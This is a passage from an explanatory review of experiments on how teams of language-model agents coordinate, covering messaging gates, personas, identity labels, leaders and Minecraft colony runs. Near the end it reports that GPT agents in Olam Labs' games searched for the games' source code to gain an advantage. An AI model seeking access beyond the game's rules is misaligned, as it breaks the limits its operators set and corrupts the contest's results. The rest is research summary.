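C is how critical the blocked job is, R is how much more easily a teammate could solve the problem, and I is how much later work depends on it. L is how easily the agent could solve it alone, and H reflects earlier requests about the same problem. The w's are weights, and C has the largest and H the smallest. The agent stays silent if the score is low and opens the channel if it is high. For scores in between, a language model decides whether to open the channel, based on a short summary of the ratings.

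Suppose the weights are 3 for C, 2 for R, I and L, and 1 for H. An agent without planks might have C = 1, R = 1, I = 0, L = 3 and H = 0, which gives 3 + 2 + 0 − 6 − 0 = −1, so it makes its own. An agent without a vital circuit part that it can't make might have C = 3, R = 1, I = 3, L = 0 and H = 0, which gives 17 and a much better reason to ask. If nobody can supply the part, the harness blocks further requests of that kind for a while and the agent works on another section of the building.

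Jian and colleagues added this to MINDcraft and tested it with GPT-4o on 200 building episodes. They measured success by how closely the finished building matched the blueprint.

| Version | Success | Actions taken | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MINDcraft | 21.5% | 184 | 78 |
| Full system | 32.8% | 134 | 11 |
| Private and public information mixed | 27.1% | 158 | 42 |
| No gate | 23.3% | 172 | 66 |
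| Gate with rules only | 27.5% | 156 | 51 |
| Gate with rules and score | 31.4% | 141 | 14 |

The full system built better while sending one-seventh as many messages. Most of the reduction came from the score, and the language model's decisions in borderline cases added little. The share of exchanges that led to a useful change in the game rose from 46% to 81%.

Sending fewer messages may not explain all of the improvement. The system also includes ordinary code that crafts, smelts or collects missing items when an agent stays silent, and this code would help even an agent working alone. The remaining messages follow a fixed format, so they are clearer as well as fewer. The researchers also wrote the test episodes and designed a quarter of them around problems that an agent can solve without help. The experiment still shows that a team can cut most of its messages and build better, so the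 amount of chat is a poor measure of teamwork.

### When chat helps and when it hinders

Chat helps most when an agent needs to know something that it can't see or work out, such as who has the sugar cane or on which turn to strike a tree. Copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies choose actions once, without communicating, knowing that the other players were copies too. It compared their results with those expected at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Pairs often did better than this when they had to choose the same action, but pairs of open-weight models did worse when they had to choose different ones. Larger teams were much less reliable.

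Shared habits therefore help agents meet at one tree but hinder them when they need to split up. A message that gives each agent its own target could help them do so.

Chat hinders a team when messages take more time or effort than they save, because the deadline is short, the agent could solve the problem alone, or the team is so large that keeping everyone informed is itself a large task. It can also hinder when agents communicate well but agree on a bad plan. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this second problem in a strategy game between two teams of two. Each player runs its own economy and army and sees only part of the map, and teammates can share what they see through chat.

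Chat improved one team's results and worsened another's. The strongest team lost when it could talk because its two agents agreed to save up for an expansion, and their armies fell behind. Artiles and colleagues then deleted that agreement from the conversation and replayed the three games. This time the agents kept producing soldiers, attacked together and won every game.

This comes close to a clean test of whether agents act on each other's messages, though it covers only three games. The agreement changed what both agents did, so they were coordinating through messages, but it also made them lose the game.

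## Does giving agents identities change how they coordinate?

Telling agents who they are, or whom they are playing with, often changes what they do, but there is much less evidence that it makes them a better team. The most direct test would be to change only the names and team labels in a game world such as Minecraft, and no experiment described here does this.

The most detailed evidence comes from a simpler game with no map or chat. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) compared groups of agents with and without personas. It also tested a theory-of-mind instruction, which asked each agent to consider what the others might do.

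### A guessing game that identical agents can't win

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

Suppose the target is 83 and every agent halves the remaining range each time, rounding 7.5 up to 8 in the fifth round:

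| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
| 5 | 8 | 80 | too low |

The target is 83, so the total is too low when all ten agents guess 8 and too high when they all guess 9. If the agents keep adjusting alike, the total swings between 80 and 90 forever, because ten identical whole-number guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten. The group wins if three agents guess 9 and seven guess 8, but the feedback gives no agent a reason to be one of the three.

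Agents can solve this by luck when their answers vary randomly. In 7,150 preliminary games, Riedl varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each additional agent lowered them by about 8%. The main experiment used ten agents and a temperature of 1.

It compared three prompts, with 200 groups each, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

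- The *plain* prompt contains the rules, the agent's past guesses and the feedback, and tells the agent to search by halving.
- The *persona* prompt adds a paragraph about an invented character, such as Andrej, a systematic Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. Each group drew its ten characters from the same list of 20.
- The *theory-of-mind* prompt keeps the persona and also tells the agent to think through what others might guess.

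The third prompt tells the agent to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", which is close to giving away the solution. If a group behaves differently with this prompt, the agents may be thinking about each other or just following the order to complement the group. Every group that received this instruction also had personas, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction works without them.

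Of the five kinds of identity information, the experiment varies only personas. No agent learns its teammates' names or gets a team label.

### Measuring synergy

Riedl wanted to know whether a group behaves as more than a collection of individuals, and used synergy as the measure. A standard example of synergy is the "exclusive or". Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and their total is right only if they choose differently:

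| First agent | Second agent | Total right? |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | no |
| high | low | yes |
| low | high | yes |
| low | low | no |

Someone who sees only one of the two agents' choices still has a 50% chance of guessing whether the total is right, so each choice alone carries 0 bits of information about the outcome. Together the two choices determine the outcome, so they carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

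In the guessing game, the main synergy score compares how well the whole group predicts its own next result with how well its members do:

```
score = I(V now; V next) − [ I(X1 now; V next) + ... + I(X10 now; V next) ]
```

V is the group's error, the total minus the target. X1 to X10 are the ten agents' guesses, each minus an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which Lowe and colleagues also used to measure signalling. Riedl sorted all values into two bins, high and low, so mutual information with the next error can't exceed 1 bit.

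If ten identical agents alternate between guessing too high and too low, their current total perfectly predicts the next one, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's guess gives the same bit on its own, and the score subtracts all ten, so it is 1 − 10 = −9. Overlap between agents lowers the score, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

A positive score doesn't prove that agents adjust to each other, either. Suppose the ten guesses vary independently along a bell curve and everyone overcorrects in response to the feedback, so high and low totals alternate. Each total then perfectly predicts whether the next is high or low, which is 1 bit of information. A single agent's guess is on the same side of average as the total only about 60% of the time, so it gives about 0.03 bits, or 0.3 bits for all ten. The score is the difference, about 0.7, even though no agent has adjusted to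 any other.

Riedl therefore compared the real scores with scores from shuffled records of the same games. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. The total stays the same, but an agent that usually guessed high no longer does, so a lower score after shuffling points to stable differences between agents. The other shuffle keeps each round's guesses together but changes the order of the rounds, in short blocks. A lower score after this shuffle means that what happens in one round depends on the round before.

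Shared feedback also links one round to the next, so reordering the rounds can't separate agents that adapt to each other from agents that each follow the feedback. A further check subtracted the behaviour of a simple program that only searches by halving, and typical scores stayed above zero. Subtracting it removes the effect of the halving search, but not the agents' independent variation around that search, which produced the 0.7 in the example.

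### What the personas and the instruction changed

Personas made the agents more consistently different from one another. Riedl tested whether a statistical model fitted a group's guesses better if each agent could have its own usual level or rate of change. More groups showed such differences with personas than with the plain prompt, and still more did with the theory-of-mind instruction.

The agents often drew on their personas in their written reasoning. One agent cited its experience of "corraling cattle" as a reason to start near the middle. Another agent, given the theory-of-mind instruction, chose 8 to "help cover the lower part" in case a teammate picked 9 or 10.

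The experiment found no link between a group's success or synergy and which personas its agents had or how varied those personas were. The personas may therefore work mainly as arbitrary labels that make otherwise identical agents behave differently. A name or number might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

Only the theory-of-mind instruction appeared to align the agents with the group's goal. The measure of alignment was how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly above zero with the instruction (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴).

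"Aligned with the goal" may be too generous, though. A group that swings endlessly between 80 and 90 is also very predictable, so this measure doesn't show whether a group is getting closer to its target. Success rates, which would show this, did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

Examining three agents together also revealed almost nothing beyond what the best pair among them did. Riedl suggests that the agents adjusted to the group's overall feedback instead of forming particular relationships with each other. That seems likely, since they couldn't see each other's guesses.

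There is some indirect evidence that coordination helped. Groups succeeded more often when they had both high synergy and high overlap in what their agents' guesses revealed (p = 0.014), but neither predicted success alone. Riedl also estimated that the theory-of-mind instruction increased synergy enough to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from roughly zero to 7, so there may be no effect.

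### How much weight the pooled result can bear

Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had synergy scores that were individually significant at p < 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was significant, with p below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both can be true because the pooled test, called Fisher's method, uses every p-value and not just those below 0.05:

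```
F = −2 × (ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln p600)
```

If there is no effect, F should be around 1,200, give or take about 100. If every group had p = 0.2, none would pass the threshold, but F would be 600 × 3.22, or about 1,930, far more than chance would produce. The test can therefore detect a slight tendency spread over hundreds of groups, even if it is too weak to show up in any one of them.

The same sensitivity makes the result fragile. With no effect, the geometric mean of the p-values would be 0.37. A geometric mean of 0.25 would be enough to produce a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶. A small bias in the shuffled comparison, repeated over 600 groups, could also produce a pooled p-value that small.

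Results from a smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, show that this concern is realistic. A similar share of its groups, 3.3%, passed individually, but the pooled p-value was 1, and chance rarely produces a value that high. The groups' scores therefore tended to be lower than those from the shuffled records, perhaps because overlap between agents lowered them. This means the shuffled records were not a neutral baseline for Llama, and they may not have been one for GPT-4.1 either.

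Even at face value, the pooled result doesn't support the idea that identities create synergy, because groups given the plain prompt also passed the synergy test. After a correction for gradual trends over time, the evidence for synergy was strongest with the plain prompt (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), weaker with personas (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) and weakest with the theory-of-mind instruction (p = 0.02).

A second test gives better evidence that the agents' guesses are linked. It measures how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. About 32% of groups passed, far more than 5%. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with the persona prompt and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

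But this ranking depends on how the data are analysed. When Riedl used three bins instead of two and corrected for the halving program, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). With three bins and the correction for time trends, only the plain and persona groups did (p = 0.991 for the theory-of-mind groups). The pooled result is therefore reasonable evidence that something links the agents' behaviour from round to round, but weak evidence of what that is or which prompt strengthens it.

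### Other models, and one that got stuck

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models, usually with 100 groups per prompt. The last three columns show the share of groups with significant differences between agents.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Differences, plain | Differences, persona | Differences, theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
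| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Personas raised the success rate by 15 percentage points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3, more than chance would easily explain with this many groups. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction did not raise it further for either model. So in the two cases where identity text clearly helped groups win, the improvement came from the personas, although GPT-4.1's results had suggested that the instruction mattered more.

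Differences between agents help only if they bring the group's total to the target. In most Llama-3.1-8B groups, the agents differed from one another even with the plain prompt, but the total usually kept swinging between too high and too low.

Qwen3, which Riedl describes as a reasoning model, often failed to answer. Its reasoning looped when the feedback would have been contradictory for an agent guessing alone, such as 8 being too low and 9 too high. Some agents treated the feedback as a contradiction and reread the instructions. Others inferred that their teammates' guesses had probably changed, but couldn't work out how and kept reconsidering.

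Making the model's answers more random didn't help. Riedl eventually added a line telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once. Qwen3's results therefore come from a different prompt, and the new line may have helped the groups win by making some agents keep their guess while others changed theirs.

### Telling an agent who its partner is

A persona describes the agent itself. Other experiments change what an agent is told about its partner, and the effects range from almost nothing to a complete reversal of behaviour.

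The smallest effects come from the experiment closest to pure coordination. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for open-ended answers, such as the name of any city in the world. In one version, two players earned a reward if their answers matched, and in another if they differed. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

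In the main experiment, models were told that their partner was "another LLM" (large language model). The researchers then changed only this description. Models told that they faced an identical copy did very slightly better, matching 1.7 percentage points more often when matching was rewarded and 2.0 points less often when differing was rewarded. Telling models that the partner was a person made them 1.2 points worse at differing and had no clear effect on matching.

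The descriptions affected the models' written reasoning much more than their answers. Models told about a copy often reasoned about it, but mostly gave the same kinds of answers as before. An agent's remarks about its teammates are therefore not reliable evidence that the identity information changed its choices.

Ballestero and colleagues helped copies more by having each model write a list of up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. This cut matching between copies from 26% to 12% among the models they tested this way. They also gave models personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. The personas made the models behave somewhat more like people, but averaged over all pairings of models, they made them worse at matching and no better at differing. Personas add variety, so they help only if the task rewards variety and the agents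 don't already have enough of it.

Descriptions of a partner matter more when cooperation involves a risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%.

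Without any mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change happened by about 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and went back to defecting at 100%.

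The researchers' explanation doesn't require any loyalty to similar agents. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. A player who plans to cooperate considers switching to defection and believes that the partner would make the same switch with probability b. Switching then earns

```
b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b
```

Continuing to cooperate earns 3, which is better whenever b is above one half. So a selfish player can cooperate with a partner who is similar enough. The models' reasoning supports this, because they nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom the common good.

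Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers for each setting. Some of the behaviour also looks more like a response to a cue than a calculation, since three models cooperated at least some of the time when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, so the result is less relevant to a team of five or ten.

In a game about sharing, telling a model that it was playing against itself sometimes increased cooperation and sometimes reduced it. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave two players ten points each in every round, for 20 rounds. Each point a player put into a common pool became 1.6 points, which the two split equally, so the contributor got back only 0.8 points and the partner also received 0.8. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or by the name of the player's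 own model. The second description was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o, for example, actually played Claude Sonnet 4.

When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximize their own payoff, being told this made it contribute 3.0 points more. The largest change for any model was about 4 points.

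Much of this depended on the prompt. The first version repeated the partner's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4's output sometimes mentioned the repetition, including one complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder". After Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, removed the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning, the largest change was 1.3 points. The versions with and without the model's name also differed in where they put the instruction to be collective or selfish.

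In a third version, each model actually played three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, although it had contributed less in the corresponding two-player games. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this version were statistically significant.

Models also make different assumptions about how well a partner reasons, depending on how the partner is described. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* has models play a number game in which perfectly rational players would all choose 0, and tells them their opponents are humans, advanced AI models, or "AI models like you". In this 2025 experiment, 21 of 28 models changed their choices with the description. In the clearest cases, the typical choice was about 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The paper calls this self-awareness, but a model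 could show the same pattern just by expecting AI opponents to reason better than people. The paper's criteria also don't require a significant difference between choices against "AI models" and "AI models like you", so many of the 21 may not have responded to the words "like you".

### Dividing agents into groups

The clearest evidence that identity labels can affect coordination comes from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which found a harmful effect. The study used mixed teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents that ran on models from three to five families, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game, at least 75% of the agents had to vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In the other, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. After each vote, every agent sent a message to two teammates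 of its choice.

All agents had the same goal and gained nothing by favouring their own family. The researchers varied only the family labels that agents saw for themselves and their teammates. They looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow each other's votes. They then scored how closely these clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Where there were no labels, they compared the clusters with the agents' real families.

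| Labels shown | Choosing a leader | Removing teammates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| true families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| shuffled families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

With shuffled labels, a Gemma agent might be labelled Qwen and see false labels on other agents too. The agents still clustered much more by label than by real model family, so they were not simply recognizing a familiar writing style. Colour labels such as teal and coral also split the teams, so the model families' reputations can't fully explain the effect.

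The split made coordination harder. With true labels, agents took about 40% more rounds to choose a leader, and success across the cooperative games fell from 96% to 81%. This is probably because agents had no other reason to prefer one candidate, so the label gave each cluster its own favourite and made a 75% majority harder to reach. The games were designed to have no right answer, but when the elected leader had to answer a difficult science question for the group, labelled teams of nine were also about 9% less likely than unlabelled ones to get it right.

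Del Giudice and colleagues gave every labelled team at least three different labels. Their results therefore don't show that a single shared label would harm a team, as when five Minecraft agents are told that they all play for team Blue. A shared label might unite the agents or do nothing. The experiments do suggest leaving out labels that divide a team into subgroups when the agents don't need them.

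In games with rival teams, agents are usually meant to favour their own side. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measured how much of this favouritism comes from the group label and how much from experience. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds of sharing points. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, with or without labels and with or without a record of the earlier rounds. The experiment covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

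When agents had to give all the points away, a label alone often produced extreme favouritism. GPT-5.4 gave its own group 9.2 points more than the other group because of the label. When it could also keep points for itself, the effect fell to 4.4. Across the models with a large effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly and showed almost no label effect in either version.

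When the models had no option to keep points, calling the groups "teams" raised the label effect to its ten-point maximum for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect stayed small under every wording when they could keep points.

Favouritism depended more on what agents had seen their group do. With that option available, a record of earlier rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real records with invented ones in which the agent's own group had favoured the other side. All 15 OpenAI models and the three Claude models then favoured the other side too. Even GPT-6 Astra showed favouritism once it had a record of groups that favoured their own members, so its even-handedness in the live games was partly due to the even splits it had seen there.

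The experiment also showed that individual names let agents connect a candidate with its record. After ten rounds, agents still favoured members of their own group when the labels were hidden, because they remembered who had belonged to which group. When the harness renamed the same candidates, this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Names similarly let Ellawela's Avalon players build reputations over 50 games.

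Dividing points is not coordination, because no agent's best choice here depends on what another is about to do. But handing over wood or food in a survival game usually leaves the giver worse off, so the version in which agents can keep points is the closer comparison. If the results carry over, an agent's willingness to help a teammate will depend more on what its teammates have done so far than on the word "team" in its prompt, provided that the harness keeps their names the same and includes their past actions in the prompt.

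## Where do roles and leaders come from when nobody assigns them?

Google DeepMind's four dragon-hunting agents, all copies of Gemini 4 Argon, started with no assigned jobs and little besides their names to tell them apart, but they began dividing up the work ten minutes into the game. In the same month, October 2026, Y Combinator published a run in which 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ended up with a leader, a rationing system and permits, also without being told to.

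Roles like these could arise from the needs of the task, the order of names in a list, chance, or imitation of human teams. Both runs and older experiments in which researchers appointed a leader offer some evidence about the causes.

### The dragon run

Faldor and colleagues told the agents very little about the game. In one paragraph, they stated the objective, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and added that "the players decide how to share the work". In the general instructions, which are the same for every environment, they asked for reusable tools, notes in a shared memory and honest reports. So the researchers assigned no roles, but they told the agents that there was work to share.

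Ten minutes after the first program ran, janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" No agent had the authority to impose its plan, but the roles settled quickly:

- gyldenia scouted for food, beds and flint.
- bulicame dug for diamonds.
- janesick smelted iron and made tools.
- auratian prepared the portal to the Nether, a dimension of lava and monsters.

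Several agents contributed to the portal. auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village, gyldenia brought flint and buckets, and janesick placed the last block of the frame. auratian lit it two seconds later, 1 hour and 42 minutes into the run. An agent is unlikely to read a result and write a new program in two seconds, so auratian's program was probably already waiting for the frame.

The team then needed twelve Eyes of Ender, which players use to find and open the portal to the dragon's dimension, the End. Each eye takes a pearl from a tall monster called an Enderman and powder from a blaze, a monster that guards fortresses in the Nether. janesick found a fortress while the other three hunted Endermen from shelters two blocks high, which Endermen are too tall to enter. The shelters protected the players because an Enderman teleports towards anyone who looks at it. After five and a half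 hours the team had 15 pearls in a shared chest. The powder took longer, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions.

A thrown eye flies towards the nearest End portal. janesick threw two from different places, recorded their flight paths and calculated where they crossed. That point was 1.3 km from the village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, 8 metres from bulicame. A player who dies in Minecraft drops what it was carrying, and the game normally deletes dropped items after five minutes. Both janesick and auratian messaged bulicame to say where the eyes were and when the game would delete them. bulicame recovered all twelve about 150 seconds before then, and the team opened the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

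The rescue is better evidence of coordination than an announcement such as "I'm ready with my bow". The messages contained a place and a deadline, both specific to that moment, and the recipient then did as requested. But Mineflayer reports nearby objects exactly, and bulicame was so close that it might have noticed the eyes without being told.

The team spent more than half the run in the End, where the dragon killed its members 69 times. At one point the dragon got stuck. The game resets the dragon only after every player has left the End, so all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other and respawned in their beds. The language-model teams in ALEM seldom managed this kind of joint action, although acting within six minutes of each other is much easier than acting in the same turn.

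About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that crystals kept healing the dragon, which the harness had told agents from the start in Li and colleagues' pre-equipped dragon fights. Auratian also worked out that the team could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing up. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

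By then 27 hours and 14 minutes had passed. The agents had run 2,783 programs, sent 229 messages and died 605 times, or about once per player every 11 minutes.

Faldor and colleagues conclude that each agent settled into a role, but their examples suggest looser roles, with agents moving from job to job. gyldenia started as the food supplier and later destroyed six of the ten crystals. bulicame went from digging for diamonds to building shelters, then landed the last blow on the dragon. Only janesick's and auratian's work looks fairly consistent. janesick mostly made tools and calculated positions, while auratian mostly opened up new areas.

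The sharing of technical knowledge is easier to document. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, almost a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it.

### What the dragon run leaves open

Faldor and colleagues are frank about the limits of their work. Mineflayer gives the agents the exact blocks and creatures around them, even behind solid rock, as well as the dragon's internal state. Its pathfinding plugin plans their routes. The game ran on the Easy setting, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The model had also learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Even with this help, 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the server restarted six times.

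The run was also the first the researchers launched and the only one they describe. They report no solo baseline and no run without chat. The single Claude agent that killed the dragon in September had purpose-built tools and played on the harder Normal setting. Faldor and colleagues cite another community project that killed the dragon on the Peaceful setting, in a fixed world chosen for fast play. Neither can serve as a solo baseline, because the models, tools and settings all differ.

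Four copies of a model can divide up a day-long task with no roles in their prompts. We don't know whether dividing the work made them finish sooner, or whether the copy named janesick would become the toolmaker again.

### Fifty agents and a directory

Y Combinator ran its three-hour colony, called Civ50, with Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for groups of agents. The only goal was to "build a thriving civilization".

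The 50 agents worked in parallel and cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point in the first 90 seconds. Ada, the agent at the top of the directory, then wrote a plan in which it asked the others to explore farther away instead of harvesting the same area, and to stop building extra storage. The plan also listed current jobs, with Cleo building a shelter, Bram mining stone and Tamsin setting priorities for food.

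*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) cites a 1986 management theory that a leader adds value only by supplying a function the team isn't otherwise getting. A leader like Ada might help for this reason. The colony had private messages but no common chat, so nobody had an overview, and Ada's plan provided one.

Then night fell. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened before minute 20. A zombie appeared while Rafe was mining coal and caught up as Rafe fled. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while putting up torches in a quarry, made fertilizer from the skeleton's bone, carried it to the farm and was killed there by a spider. Agents that died came back to life straight away and lost only the gear they were carrying, but on later nights the agents huddled in shelters and took fewer risks. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional building and distant scouting, and to "idle in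 lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks".

The colony acquired a ration ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators. Agents messaged Ada for approval. Under Ada's food memo, Ines had to confirm that a hungry agent had received and eaten its food before marking the agent as served. Four agents spent 11 minutes deciding which single agent could spread bone meal, a fertilizer, on one wheat field, according to *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

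The bureaucracy probably explains little of the hunger. The bone-meal discussion took 44 of about 9,000 agent-minutes in the run, or half of one percent. Ada's order to stay idle probably wasted far more time. It kept agents out of danger, but it also made work depend on an assignment from someone who was already handling requests from dozens of others.

Food was also short before the rules existed. Ada's first plan lists six wheat plants. Three wheat make one loaf of bread, so the first harvest would have produced two loaves for 50 agents. Scarcity very likely led to rationing, and the rationing and permits then took time and attention that the agents needed for growing food. Evidence from a single colony can't show how much of the hunger came from the early shortage and how much from the rules.

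The two October runs differ sharply in how much the agents talked and how often they died:

| | Dragon team | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 50 |
| Duration | 27 hours 14 minutes | 3 hours |
| Messages | 229 | about 5,900 |
| Messages per agent per hour | 2 | 39 |
| Deaths | 605 | 34 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 5.6 | 0.2 |

Dying carried little penalty in either world, but the dragon team treated it as routine and even used it to leave the End, while the colony organised itself around avoiding it. The teams' goals may explain much of this difference. A team that has to kill a dragon can always identify the next thing it needs, whereas "a thriving civilization" has no definite next step, and the phrase encourages a model to set up a government. The models, harnesses and group sizes also differed.

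### GPT teams against Claude teams

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had GPT-6.1 Sol teams play against teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team defends a bed and tries to destroy its opponents' beds, each side had ten agents. 凤凰网 describes the GPT team as more aggressive, with more complex tactics, and the Claude team as mostly defensive. When a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, GPT agents worked out the problem and passed a workaround to their teammates, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks couldn't be broken and gave up. The article doesn't give the score or the number of matches for Bed Wars, so these descriptions could rest on very few games.

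In Mindustry, a game that combines factory building with real-time combat, teams of 50 played seven matches, and GPT won six. If the teams had been equally good, one of them would still have won at least six of the seven matches one time in eight, so the result is at most weak evidence that the GPT team was better.

The researchers compared the GPT team to a swarm, with finely divided tasks and constant messages. The Claude team seemed to have a single leader but reached agreement in a fairly democratic way. The researchers thought the swarm's style suited a game that demands quick reactions. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology site ZDNet, reports that the GPT agents also looked for the games' source code to gain an advantage, while the Claude agents did not. This difference may have contributed to the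 score.

In the game Civ50, 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol deferred to Ada, but in another game, Mindustry, 50 copies worked as a swarm without an obvious leader. Ada's position therefore can't have come from a fixed habit of the model.

### Earlier teams, with and without appointed leaders

Reports of unassigned roles in Minecraft go back at least to 2024, when the start-up Altera ran Project Sid, a set of simulations with up to 1,000 language-model agents at a time. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* quotes Altera's researchers as writing that the agents were "autonomously developing specialized roles" and followed and changed collective rules. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* adds that the roles appeared after "just a nudge through text prompting". How much the agents did on their own depends on what the prompts contained,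 because a prompt that suggested a village with many trades would have steered them toward specializing.

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared teams with and without a leader. The agents did housework in a simulated home, such as collecting food and drink for afternoon tea. Each prompt named the agent and its teammates, whom it described as friends. One version added nothing else, another made Agent_1 the leader, and a third told the agents to elect a new leader every ten steps. The study measured a team's speed by how few steps it took, and its communication by how many tokens the agents wrote to each other per step.

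| Team | No leader | Agent_1 leads | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | 57.8 steps, 67 tokens | 54.7 steps, 55 tokens | 49.2 steps, 135 tokens |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | 103.0 steps, 54 tokens | 92.9 steps, 60 tokens | ignored the request |
| One GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 agents | 81.1 steps, 54 tokens | 73.3 steps, 56 tokens | not reported |

An appointed leader made all three teams 5% to 10% faster, but with 20 runs per version, only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and only barely, in a one-sided test. When GPT-4 led two agents running on Meta's Llama2-70B, the team was slower, taking 84 steps compared with 77 without a leader and 76 with a Llama agent as leader. These step counts seem to come from only a few runs each.

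The leaderless teams didn't lack agents willing to give orders. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 label the messages and found that roughly half of the labelled behaviour consisted of assigning tasks, correcting others or asking for help. Fewer than 10% of messages asked what to do. The result was a good deal of useless talk, which they sorted into six types:

| Type | What the agents wrote |
|---|---|
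| Duplicated message | Agent_1 tells Agent_3 that it will check the stove, and Agent_2 tells Agent_3 the same thing about Agent_1 |
| Repeated command | two agents both send Agent_1 to the bathroom for the wine |
| Conflicting command | Agent_1 sends Agent_3 to the bathroom cabinet, and Agent_2 sends it to the kitchen |
| Conflicting plans | Agent_3 promises one teammate to search the kitchen appliances and another to search the bedroom and bathroom |
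| Improper delegation | Agent_1 asks Agent_2 to go through the kitchen cabinets, and Agent_2 passes the job on to Agent_3 |
| Ignored request | Agent_2 asks what Agent_3 found in the living room, and Agent_3 answers about the bathroom |

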